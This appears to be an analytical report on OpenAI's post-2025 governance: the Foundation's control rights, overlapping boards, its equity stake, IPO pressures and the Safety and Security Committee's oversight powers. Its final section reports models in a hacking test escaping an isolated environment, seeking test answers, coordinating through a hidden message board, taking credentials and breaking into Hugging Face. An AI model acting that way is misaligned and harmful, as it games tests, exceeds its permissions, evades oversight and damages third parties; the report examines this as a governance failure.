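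Investors would find it hard to remove a director over the Foundation's objection. When the deal closed, the Foundation owned 26 percent of the company and Microsoft about 27 percent. If each share carries one vote, removal would need the support of about nine-tenths of the shares the Foundation does not own, which is impossible without Microsoft. New share issues dilute the Foundation's stake and make removal somewhat easier. The Foundation would also choose the replacement, so investors could not install their own candidate. The threat of removal might still influence a director who is considering an expensive delay.

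In October 2025, OpenAI also adopted bylaws that changed the rule for dismissing its chief executive. A simple majority of the nonprofit's board could previously dismiss Altman, but it now takes two-thirds of OpenAI Group's non-employee directors. These details come from an analysis by David Schizer, the expert Musk's side hired for the trial, as summarised in Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026).

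The change in who votes matters more than the higher fraction. When the deal closed, a dismissal would have required the votes of five of the nonprofit's eight directors under the old rule, and required four of the company's six non-employee directors under the new one, which is no harder. By autumn 2026 the Foundation had eleven directors and the company had nine, eight of them non-employees. Either rule would then have required six votes, but under the new one they have to come from eight people instead of eleven. Apart from Altman, the only Foundation directors who can't vote on a dismissal are the two who don't also sit on the company's board.

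Six of the Foundation's eleven directors could still get around this by replacing the company's directors with people willing to dismiss Altman, though that would mean removing colleagues, and possibly themselves, from the company's board.

### Decisions that need the Foundation's approval

As long as the Foundation holds the Class N stock, OpenAI Group needs its written approval to:

- amend the company's corporate governance guidelines
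- change the part of its certificate that states the mission
- sell or merge the company, or sell material assets
- issue more Class N stock
- create other stock that can vote in the election of directors, with an exception for some issues of Class B common stock
- change its certificate or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the holder of Class N stock

These approvals prevent the company from diluting the Foundation's vote, or moving its technology into a business the Foundation does not control, without the Foundation's consent. They do not cover the decisions that usually create commercial pressure, such as selling shares that carry no vote on directors, signing very large contracts for computing power, or launching products. If a computing contract later makes a delay unaffordable, the Foundation will have had no formal chance to reject that contract.

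The agreement also lets the Foundation's board decide to give up the Class N stock, which would end all six approval rights and the power to appoint directors. The board would have to justify giving up the stock as serving the charity's purpose, but a board that wanted to do so could argue that a large payment in return would fund a great deal of good.

The Foundation must give California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company, a material cut in the rights of Class N stock, or a move of either organization's headquarters out of the state. The attorney general can hire experts to examine the proposal at the Foundation's expense, and an incomplete notice does not count as filed. Surrendering the Class N stock is not listed. It would presumably be a change of control, so California would probably be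 notified, but the memorandum does not define the term. The notice gives the state time to go to court but does not give it a veto.

Investors might well use a stock market listing to ask the Foundation for concessions. OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a listing in June 2026, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). A listing does not by itself cancel the Class N rights, but Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to confirm that they will survive and to publish any approval the Foundation gives during the process.

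### One mission, with priority on safety

OpenAI Group must have the same mission as the Foundation. This term prevents a split that was possible under the 2024 plan, in which the charity could have turned to general philanthropy while the company pursued the technology. The term does not specify how the company should act on the mission. Ebrahim (2026) observes that a PBC's board decides how to weigh the interests it must consider.

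The states did remove that discretion on safety and security issues, where the company's certificate requires directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. This partly answers the critics' objection of May 2025. If an investor sues over a costly safety delay, the directors can now argue that the certificate barred them from considering the cost to stockholders.

The priority's scope depends on what counts as a safety and security issue, and OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets the phrase. A decision to hold back a model because it might help someone build a weapon clearly qualifies. A decision to train the next model faster because a rival is catching up could be a safety issue or an ordinary business one, and the same directors both classify the issue and decide it. Not For Private Gain regretted that the priority does not explicitly cover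 lobbying, where a company's commercial interests can also conflict with its mission.

The company must also publish the OpenAI Charter as the principles it will use to carry out the mission. The Charter contains the promise to stop competing with a safer rival that comes close to AGI, and a lawyer in Jennings's office called it "one of the key concessions that we got". OpenAI left the promise out of its April 2026 principles, but the Charter on its website still included it in September. The promise is not in the certificate, so it has much less legal force than the rule about safety decisions.

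### Two boards with mostly the same members

When the restructuring closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on OpenAI Group's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the Foundation committee that can halt a model's release. OpenAI defends the overlap as a way "to avoid fragmented governance". This argument has some merit, because the directors who fired Altman in 2023 had complained that management told them too little, and a director who also sits on the company's board routinely sees its plans and budgets.

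But the overlap weakens the Foundation's main power, because its directors would have to use that power against themselves. Not For Private Gain argues that if these directors are loyal mainly to the company, the right to choose directors mostly strengthens them against large stockholders such as Microsoft.

The restructuring also created a conflict of duties. Before October 2025, one board managed the whole enterprise, with the mission as its overriding duty. Now the same people must serve only the charity's purpose when they act as Foundation directors, but must also weigh stockholders' interests when they act as company directors. The two duties coincide on safety and security issues but can conflict on other questions, such as what the company owes the Foundation or whether the Foundation should give up its Class N stock.

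Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training in their separate duties from the company's own chief compliance officer, working with outside lawyers. The training may help directors who confuse the two roles, but it can do little about a director who understands them and favours the company.

### A second Foundation-only director

The states also required that, within a year, a second director serve only on the Foundation's board. On September 9, 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at the company. He also joined the SSC.

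The appointment meets Delaware's version of the requirement, which calls for two such directors, including the SSC's chair. California's version calls for "at least one current NFP director", meaning a director of the nonprofit, in addition to the chair. If "current" means someone already on the board in October 2025, a newcomer does not qualify. OpenAI had said that a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board, which suggests that it once expected to move an existing member off the company's board. But "current" could also reasonably mean someone who is a director when the deadline arrives, and even OpenAI's critics have accepted the appointment as meeting the requirement.

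The difference matters because moving an existing director would have reduced the number of people with two loyalties, whereas adding Christiano left all of them in place. But Not For Private Gain had asked for a new, independent director with relevant expertise, and probably few people fit that description better. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years. He said his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour they can verify.

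Critics were less impressed by the timing of the appointment, which came after OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics of the restructuring published in October 2026, describes the appointment as closer to public relations than to proactive governance. Christiano and Kolter would need the support of four of the other nine directors to win a vote of the full Foundation board.

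In July OpenAI had also appointed David Vélez, the founder of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, chief executive of the bank BNY, to both boards. OpenAI's website features both companies as customers. Customers have reason to want safe products, but also to want them soon and at a good price.

### Who counts as independent

A majority of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent, meaning that they are not employees or managers and have no relationship or interest that might compromise their judgement. Only independent directors may sit on the committees for audit and risk, pay, and nominations and governance. These terms prevent executives from filling the board with their subordinates, which is a concern because Altman, Brockman and Sutskever held half the seats in 2023.

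The company's board decides for itself whether a director's outside interests compromise their independence. Altman is the only employee among the nine directors, so the other eight are independent if employment is the test. The majority is much less secure if business ties also count. Taylor runs Sierra, an AI company that partners with OpenAI. Adam D'Angelo owns equity in Cerebras, a chip company with which OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract about two months after the restructuring, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. If the board excluded those two along with Vélez and Vince, only four directors would remain independent, one short of a majority. None of this shows that any of them has put private interests first, but the company meets the requirement for an independent majority only on a fairly generous definition of independence.

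### What the company owes the Foundation

The 2025 agreements require OpenAI Group to give the Foundation, free of charge, the services it reasonably needs for its mission, including access to employees, advanced research and AI models. They do so because a charity without staff would struggle to use its vote well. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The company cannot end the arrangement without the Foundation's written consent.

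On paper this is one of the strongest terms, because the company can't deny its overseer information or expertise. But the Foundation has to ask for them, and nearly everyone who would ask also sits on the company's board. The contract is not public. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to oversee the company, although it had hired several people to make grants. The Foundation also had no chief executive. Taylor testified at the Musk trial that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so the remark does not prove that the board neglects oversight, but his description sounds much like the charity that OpenAI proposed in 2024.

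### The missing word "safely"

Fortune (2026) compared the descriptions of OpenAI's mission in its tax filings over the years. The 2024 filing dropped the word "safely" and a phrase about being unconstrained by the need for a financial return. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, argued that with no explicit reference to safety in either organisation's mission, "it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it".

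Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, thinks the deletion matters little, and there are good grounds for that view. A charity's certificate of incorporation sets its legal purpose, and the description on a tax form does not change it. OpenAI also says it had already shortened the mission to ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity" around 2019, when it created the for-profit. The *OpenAI Report Card* presents the deletion as part of the restructuring, which makes it seem more sudden than it was. The Delaware Department of Justice, one of the two offices that would bring a case, also interprets the mission as including the safe development and distribution of AGI.

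Ebrahim's concern still has some force because the rule on safety decisions requires directors to consider only the mission, which does not mention safety. A board could sincerely conclude that releasing a risky model early would benefit humanity, for example by curing diseases sooner. That conclusion would be harder to defend if the mission included the word "safely". But adding the word would not have settled the question, because people who agree that AI should be safe disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

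### Reports and meetings

Delaware law lets a PBC keep its benefit report private, but the states require OpenAI Group to publish one at least once a year demonstrating its progress toward the mission. Members of the Foundation's mission and strategy committee must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior company staff must be available every quarter. The meetings allow officials to ask about problems before they lead to lawsuits. The public doesn't know what the participants have discussed or how often they have met.

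The agreements do not specify what the annual report must contain. OpenAI could satisfy the wording with a list of useful products and charitable grants. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to explain how it defines safety and security issues, when the SSC has used its powers and how directors handle their two loyalties. It also asked whether OpenAI remains committed to its promise to assist a rival, and how it has prepared to do so.

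OpenAI had published no report by September 2026 and does not seem to have published one by early December, more than a month after the restructuring's first anniversary. The memorandum sets no exact date, and a report on the full first year might reasonably come out some time after that year ends, so it is too early to call this a clear breach. Anthropic, whose agreement with its investors includes no such promise to a state, has already published its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), which ends with a commentary by the trust that elects most of its board.

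## The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake

The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that appoints OpenAI's directors, also owns a large part of the company, so it loses money along with the other stockholders when a product is delayed. When the restructuring closed in October 2025, the Foundation held 26 percent of OpenAI Group, worth about $130 billion. Fortune put Microsoft's 27 percent at around $135 billion. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. All of them own conventional stock, which rises in proportion to the company's value, with no cap on gains.

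The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to obtain more shares later. The warrant has value at the end of its 15-year term only if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold. The higher the price goes above that level, the more shares the Foundation gets. OpenAI calls the extra equity "significant" but does not give a formula.

### Dilution since the closing

Each time OpenAI sells new shares, the existing holders' percentages fall. OpenAI said that Microsoft would have held 32.5 percent, not 27, without the funding rounds shortly before the restructuring. At the end of March 2026, OpenAI raised $122 billion in a much larger round at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). If that valuation includes the new money and OpenAI issued shares for all of it, the new investors own about 14 percent of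 the company and the Foundation's stake has fallen from 26 percent to about 22.

Other figures suggest a smaller drop. According to a post on bubbles.town, Microsoft's quarterly filing still put Microsoft's stake at about 27 percent on March 31, but the filing may not count shares from a round that was just closing. Parameter reported on an unofficial ownership table, posted online in April, that listed the Foundation at 25.8 percent. The table is weak evidence because its compiler apparently worked from public filings and private share sales. Amazon also had not yet paid $35 billion of its part of the round, and OpenAI may not have issued those shares. The Foundation probably owns between 22 and 26 percent, and its stake will keep falling if OpenAI raises anything like the hundreds of billions of dollars it says it needs for computing.

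A smaller percentage can still be worth more. At the March valuation, 22 percent of OpenAI was worth about $190 billion.

### What the charity owns and gives away

The Foundation's tax filing for 2025 valued its equity at $140.2 billion at the end of the year and its rights to further shares at $26.8 billion. The New York Times obtained the filing, and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the newspaper's report. By this count, the Foundation has more assets than Harvard University or the Gates Foundation. It started the year with about $14 million. The $26.8 billion is presumably the value of the warrant. If so, it is an estimate of the present value of a payment in 2040 that may never come.

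The Foundation can spend very little of this. The Chronicle of Philanthropy noted that most of the Foundation's wealth exists on paper, and quoted Orson Aguilar, a leader of the EyesOnOpenAI coalition of nonprofits, asking whether it was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk".

The OpenAI Foundation's grants in 2025 came to about $41 million, or roughly 25 cents for every $1,000 of assets. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Foundation received its shares only in late October. Nearly all the money, $40.5 million, went to 208 community organisations in December, according to the Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*.

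The Foundation has promised much more. On the day the restructuring closed, *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) announced a $25 billion commitment, with no deadline, to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", meaning technical protection against the risks of AI. The following March, Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* said the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year, partly towards the $25 billion. At that rate the pledge would take more than 25 years to fulfil, although Taylor said the Foundation was ramping up. TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* reported that by early December 2026 the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars.

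To pay the rest, the Foundation will almost certainly have to sell shares or borrow against them. OpenAI's losses were widening in August 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*), so dividends are unlikely soon. The Foundation's plans for medical research therefore depend on OpenAI's share price.

### A capped claim compared with ordinary shares

Before October 2025, the nonprofit had a right to whatever remained after the investors had reached their caps. This was not a fixed percentage.

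In a simplified example of the old structure, investors put in $1 billion with a cap of 100 times their money, and nobody else has a claim. The first $100 billion the company pays out goes to the investors, and everything after that goes to the nonprofit. With 26 percent of the stock and no cap, the nonprofit now gets 26 cents of every dollar paid out, starting with the first.

| Total paid out | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Nonprofit's share with 26 percent |
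|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $0 | $13 billion |
| $100 billion | $0 | $26 billion |
| $135 billion | $35 billion | $35 billion |
| $500 billion | $400 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $900 billion | $260 billion |

The two claims are equal when the total is about $135 billion, because 26 percent of that is about $35 billion, which is also what remains after subtracting $100 billion. The charity does better with the shares below that point and with the capped arrangement above it, where the difference grows by 74 cents for each additional dollar.

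The real caps were more complicated than those in the example. OpenAI expected later investors to accept lower multiples, but those investors put in far larger sums, so the total that investors could collect before the nonprofit was well over $100 billion. Employees also held stakes, and Microsoft had negotiated its own terms. Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine estimated that the old caps added up to about $272 billion. Using his figure, the two claims are equal at a total payout of about $368 billion, and a payout of $500 billion would have given the nonprofit $228 billion instead of the example's $400 billion. The example also ignores the warrant, which helps the Foundation if OpenAI grows enormously, and dilution, which hurts it.

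The nonprofit's old claim is more valuable than it looks because nobody knows how much OpenAI will eventually pay out. Suppose the company is equally likely to pay out $1 trillion or nothing, for an average of $500 billion. A 26 percent stake is then worth $130 billion on average. Under Levine's caps, the old claim would bring in either $728 billion or nothing, an average of $364 billion. The nonprofit gave up a claim that would probably have paid nothing for many years but could have become very large.

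### Was the charity fairly paid?

In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz estimated the nonprofit's loss at more than $250 billion and thought there was a plausible case for over $500 billion. In his view, most of OpenAI's possible future profits still belonged to the nonprofit when its board gave them to investors. The Midas Project, a watchdog group he quotes, made a similar complaint and recalled Greg Brockman's statement that "all but a fraction" of the value would return to the world.

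Mowshowitz grants that new investors might have insisted on uncapped shares. But he sees no reason for lifting the caps on existing investments, which he says gave Microsoft and others hundreds of billions of dollars "in exchange for nothing". He also dismisses the idea that investors would otherwise have asked for their money back, since they had bought in at valuations below $200 billion and the company was by then worth $500 billion.

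OpenAI replies that the nonprofit's board took independent financial advice and approved the terms unanimously. Taylor added that the charity now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". This is a real advantage, because under the caps the charity could have waited decades for its first dollar, and it would have received nothing if OpenAI had become merely a very successful company. The charity can sell shares much sooner, and money for medical research or protection against AI risks may do more good before AGI than after it.

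The states' answers are less specific. Delaware News (2025) says that Jennings, advised by an investment bank, sought fair treatment for the nonprofit both financially and in its access to OpenAI's technology. Rob Bonta told Fortune that California had secured concessions to "ensure charitable assets are used for their intended purpose", which concerns how the charity uses its assets, not whether it received enough. According to Mowshowitz's paraphrase of California's agreement with OpenAI, OpenAI's own board stated that the deal was fair. Neither OpenAI's account of its structure nor Bonta's statement puts a value on the claim the nonprofit gave up, so outsiders can't check the price.

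The critics are probably right that 26 percent was worth less than the old claim, at least to anyone who believed OpenAI's own predictions. A board that still believed the company's 2019 forecasts would have needed a very good reason to make the swap. But "theft" is too strong a word, because the charity's directors approved the deal and two attorneys general reviewed it.

The size of the loss is much less certain. Investors who valued OpenAI at $500 billion already knew that it planned to remove the caps, so the figure may overstate what the company was worth with the caps in place. The highest estimates also depend on profits that no company has ever made. Mowshowitz quotes one calculation that values OpenAI at $30.9 trillion, but he calls it "deeply silly".

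The Foundation also received better terms on control than many observers had expected. Mowshowitz was "reasonably happy" with these terms and thought they would matter more than its share of the profits if they lasted and the Foundation used them wisely. He worried that a charity that gives up its financial rights tends to lose its control rights later.

### What a delay would cost the Foundation

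If OpenAI's directors held back a new model for several months and the delay cut the value of the company's stock by 10 percent, the Foundation's stake would lose about $14 billion in value, based on the figures in the 2025 filing. That is more than half of the Foundation's $25 billion pledge and over 300 times what it gave away that year. The people responsible for judging whether the model is safe would therefore reduce their own charity's assets by delaying its release.

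The incentive could still do harm even though none of the $14 billion would have gone to the directors personally. A director who wants to cure Alzheimer's disease, one of the Foundation's first priorities, can sincerely believe that the money would save lives. The Foundation also plans to pay for independent safety tests of AI models, so a director could argue that releasing a risky model will fund safety. Directors may find it harder to recognise a conflict of interest when the money is for a good cause.

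The old claim did not always give the nonprofit a safer incentive. If OpenAI was going to pay out less than the caps, a delay cost the nonprofit nothing. But if OpenAI was heading for $1 trillion, a 10 percent reduction would have cost the nonprofit the full $100 billion, compared with $26 billion under a 26 percent stake. Most decisions about whether to release a product this month or next fall into the first case, so the change probably makes routine caution more expensive for the Foundation.

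Owning shares also gives the Foundation some reason to be careful. A serious accident could bring lawsuits, new regulation and lost customers, which would lower the value of its stake. But the share price reflects only the harm to OpenAI. An owner who cared only about the share price would prefer a 9 percent chance of losing the whole investment to a certain loss of 10 percent of it. Paul Christiano's estimate of a 4 percent risk of catastrophic loss of control over the next year is below that threshold, though most people would consider such a risk intolerable.

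The main legal protection is the rule that keeps stockholders' financial interests out of safety and security decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026) considers it the most important concession the states obtained. Since the Foundation is itself a stockholder, the rule most naturally means that directors cannot consider its $14 billion loss either. But the Foundation has to spend its money on the same mission that the directors must consider, so someone could argue that its loss counts as a loss to humanity. The rule would be clearer if it explicitly excluded the value of the Foundation's shares from the mission.

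Even a clear rule can govern only the reasons directors give, because they will still know what a delay would cost. The rule can keep the share price out of the minutes, and a director who favors a delay can cite it when colleagues mention the cost.

### Selling the shares and keeping the vote

The Foundation could remove most of the conflict by selling its ordinary shares and investing the proceeds elsewhere. Its control comes from its Class N stock and, under the agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), lasts as long as it holds that stock. After the sale, it would still choose OpenAI's directors but would lose little if they delayed a product. It would also have cash for grants.

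*We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Aguilar and Bracy, 2026) presents this as a risk that investors should know about, because a charity that must put its mission above the share price could control the company without having a financial stake in it. That warning is right, but the same arrangement would be good for safety. It is close to Anthropic's, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company.

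In practice the Foundation can't sell $140 billion of stock quickly. OpenAI is a private company, so there are few buyers for a stake that large, and they would wonder why the most influential shareholder wanted to sell. The directors must also manage the charity's assets prudently, and critics who think the nonprofit got too little in 2025 would object if it sold early and the price then rose. If the Foundation sold gradually, it would still want a high price before each sale, so the conflict would take several years to shrink. The warrant could remain even after the Foundation sold its last ordinary share, and it rewards the Foundation only for very large growth.

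Selling the stake would also make directors a little easier to remove. If each share carries one vote, the other stockholders now need about nine-tenths of their shares to remove a director without the Foundation's support. If the Foundation owned no shares, they would need two-thirds. The Foundation would keep control of the board, but a director who supported an expensive delay would have less protection.

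### What a stock market listing would change

An initial public offering (IPO) would let the Foundation sell its shares in stages on a public market. Selling would help it pay for its $25 billion pledge and reduce its dependence on a single company. At a valuation of $1 trillion, a figure reported in the press, its 26 percent stake would be worth $260 billion, or less after dilution.

A stock market listing would also show directors, within minutes of announcing a delay, how much it had reduced the company's value, which directors of a private company can only guess. Employees with shares would see their savings fall at the same time. Lawsuits would be easier to start as well, because the holding that stockholders need to challenge how the board balances competing interests would fall from about $17 billion, at OpenAI's March valuation, to $2 million. Suits over safety decisions would probably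 still fail, but investors would be free to sell their shares.

Bloomberg reported that $35 billion of Amazon's $50 billion investment depends on OpenAI either going public or reaching a technological milestone. A board that postpones the IPO for safety reasons therefore risks delaying this money too.

The paperwork for a listing might resolve some open questions, such as exactly how much the Foundation now owns. Aguilar and Bracy's coalition has asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, to make OpenAI fully disclose the risks of its governance. They say the SEC has proposed lighter disclosure rules for companies with high valuations. They also report that California's attorney general confirmed, in response to a records request, that his office was still investigating OpenAI.

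OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially filed for an IPO but had not chosen a date. It said there were "things we want to do that are likely easier as a private company" (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). In August its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told staff that OpenAI would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up. Altman then ruled out 2026 in a September interview (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He said that "given everything happening with safety" it would be an "ill-advised moment" to go public, and that OpenAI had to be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders".

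Altman was describing the same problem that the Foundation's stake creates, and he was right that slowing down would be harder with public investors watching. But the postponement is weak evidence that OpenAI will put safety before money, because the company also had commercial reasons to wait. The New York Times had reported in June that OpenAI was already leaning towards 2027, largely because shares in Musk's SpaceX had fallen after their listing.

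In November, Brockman said he expected OpenAI to be ready for an IPO in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of that month, the same as two months earlier, and its quarterly performance was running nearly 20 percent below internal projections, according to a summary alongside EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). If growth stays slow, OpenAI will have to impress investors before it lists, and a long delay to a new model would be especially damaging then.

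## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and model releases

The OpenAI Foundation's board can stop an unsafe product more directly through its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) than through the slow process of choosing directors.

### From Altman's committee to Kolter's

OpenAI's board created the committee in May 2024. According to Fortune (2024), Altman had dismantled an AI safety team weeks earlier, and the safety leaders Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike had recently left the company. OpenAI (2024) named four directors to lead the committee: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, the former Sony general counsel Nicole Seligman, and Altman. Five senior employees also joined, including the chief scientist and the heads of security and preparedness. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and its first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safeguards. It could improve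 the company's procedures, but it was badly placed to overrule Altman because most of its members were Altman and his subordinates.

One of the review's recommendations was to make the committee independent. In September 2024, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, would chair it. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general. Altman and the employees were no longer members. Company leaders would brief the committee on safety tests before major releases, and the committee could, "along with the full board", delay a release until the company dealt with its concerns. One of the first models the committee reviewed was o1.

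The change made the committee independent of management but not of the business. While a single board governed both the charity and the company, it hardly mattered which one the committee belonged to. After the 2025 restructuring, the committee had to belong to one or the other.

### Powers under the 2025 agreements

The two states kept the committee at the Foundation. If it had moved to OpenAI Group, its members would have been directors of a company with stockholders. Paragraphs 8 to 11 of the agreement with the California Attorney General set out the committee's powers.

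Paragraph 8 requires directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and explicitly applies this rule to everything the committee's members do in that role. This matters because D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman also sit on the company's board. They must set stockholders' interests aside when they review a model, and the company's other directors must do the same when they respond.

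Paragraph 9 requires a contract between the Foundation and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. The contract is necessary because OpenAI Group is a separate corporation, and a committee of the Foundation's board has no automatic authority over it. With the contract, the committee doesn't have to persuade the company's directors or wait for the Foundation to replace them. The company must promptly give California a copy of the contract and any material amendment.

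Under paragraph 11, the committee can require "mitigation measures", including halting a release, even when the model is within the risk thresholds of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for judging whether a model is safe enough to release. The committee can therefore act on a danger that the tests don't measure, or if it suspects the tests are wrong. Without this paragraph, managers could answer any objection by pointing out that the model had passed its tests.

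Under paragraph 10, the chair does not sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings and those of its committees. He receives everything the company's directors regularly receive, plus any other safety information they are given. Paul Christiano, who joined the committee in September 2026, is also a non-voting observer on the company's board, according to the OpenAI Foundation. These rights are generous, but they depend on what management tells the company's directors, so the chair has no right under this paragraph to hear about a problem the directors don't know about.

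The Foundation can also materially change the committee's authority without California's consent, although it must notify the state first. Because the two boards overlap, the people the committee is supposed to restrain could vote to weaken it, but the notice would give the attorney general time to object in court.

### Undefined and unpublished terms

The approval right covers "safety and security", which the agreement does not define. Kolter interprets the phrase broadly. He told the Associated Press that it covers "the entire swath" of issues that arise with widely used AI systems, from help with weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that damage people's mental health (Fortune, 2025). His interpretation is influential while he is chair, but it doesn't bind the company or his successor.

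Releasing a powerful new model is plainly a safety issue, but it is less clear whether the committee must approve a risky internal experiment or a contract to supply a military customer. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to reveal whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

As of September 2026, OpenAI had not published the contract that creates the approval right or the board resolution of September 15, 2024 that first set out the committee's authority. The California agreement quotes one phrase from the resolution and describes the approval right as "consistent with current practice", but outsiders don't know what that practice was. Bonta's office should have the contract and so be able to check whether the company is complying with it, but the public and prospective IPO investors can't. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the committee's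 contractual rights will remain in force after a listing.

### Two formal requests for delay

OpenAI's employees do most of the work of judging a model, so the SSC mainly reviews evidence they have gathered. Under the Preparedness Framework, as Alex Goryachev explains it, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the company's leaders then decide what to do, with oversight from the SSC. About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, according to coverage of Kolter's trial testimony reposted by techyes.

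For a long time, outsiders did not know whether the committee had ever objected to anything. Kolter would not say in his 2025 interview whether it had halted a release. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company.

Kolter testified at the Musk trial on May 12, 2026, that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models." He said it had asked for more information before its final review on many other occasions, which had also delayed the model. He also said nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

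Kolter's testimony is the best available evidence about the committee because he spoke under oath about events he had taken part in. It also suited OpenAI, which was defending itself against the charge that it had abandoned its mission. The public does not know which models he meant, how long the delays lasted or what the committee was worried about. Both requests for delay may also date from before the 2025 agreements, because the committee has been able to delay models since September 2024.

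The lack of resistance has two plausible explanations. OpenAI's managers may accept that the committee is entitled to stop them, which would be a large improvement on 2023, when directors complained that they learned of launches from other people. Or the committee may have asked only for delays that did the company little harm. Even modest requests are useful, because a company that has waited twice will find it harder to refuse the third time. But they don't show what would happen if the committee tried to stop a launch that the company badly needed.

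The informal delays may matter more than the formal ones. The committee can ask for missing test results without having to prove that a model is dangerous, and management has to supply them before the review can finish. This suits a small group of outside directors, who can recognise insufficient evidence more easily than they can run their own tests, but it works only for problems they know to ask about.

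### What the committee knew about the Hugging Face break-in

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills with some of their usual safeguards switched off, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The models got out and searched for the answers to the test. Hundreds of agents, which are copies of a model working on separate tasks, coordinated through a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's infrastructure.

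OpenAI published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, in August 2026. The following timeline combines it with details from Not For Private Gain.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the hacking test but advised that stopping it "was not required" |
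| July 4–5 | The agents' activity crashed an internal service, and OpenAI opened a security incident |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumed the tests after making repairs |
| July 10–12 | Agents obtained Hugging Face credentials and broke into its systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face publicly reported a break-in |
| July 19–20 | A security alert led OpenAI to investigate and to connect its models to the break-in |
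| July 21 | OpenAI disclosed its involvement |

OpenAI thus had some warning roughly seven weeks before it made the incident public. It has described contact with the committee only from the end of that period onward. In its July disclosure, OpenAI said the committee was overseeing the review of the incident and receiving regular briefings on new security controls and their impact. A spokesperson also told Fortune (2026) that the committee was overseeing the review. A week after the disclosure, OpenAI said it would go through its findings with the committee and the Safety Advisory Group once the review was complete. The long account it published in August does not mention the committee.

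Whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings is not public, but it seems unlikely. OpenAI said that the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know the message board existed or understand the significance of the agents' communications, although another team had seen some of this activity in May. If the managers responsible for security had not received this information, the committee's part-time directors probably had not either.

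The 2023 board believed that Altman had kept things from it. In this case, the company itself had not put the evidence together, so the chair's right to attend meetings and receive the directors' papers would have been little help even if nobody had hidden anything.

The committee may bear more responsibility for the conditions under which OpenAI ran the tests. OpenAI had software that checked its models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not use it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The committee's remit covers safety practices in "model development and deployment", so it could have asked whether OpenAI monitored its most dangerous experiments. It is not known whether the committee asked, or whether OpenAI thought it needed the committee's approval to run the experiments.

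The power to halt a release would have made no difference, because the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. This is a weakness of oversight centred on launches, since a model can do damage while the company is still training or testing it, months before any final review. The approval right may extend to those earlier stages, but that depends on the terms of an unpublished contract.

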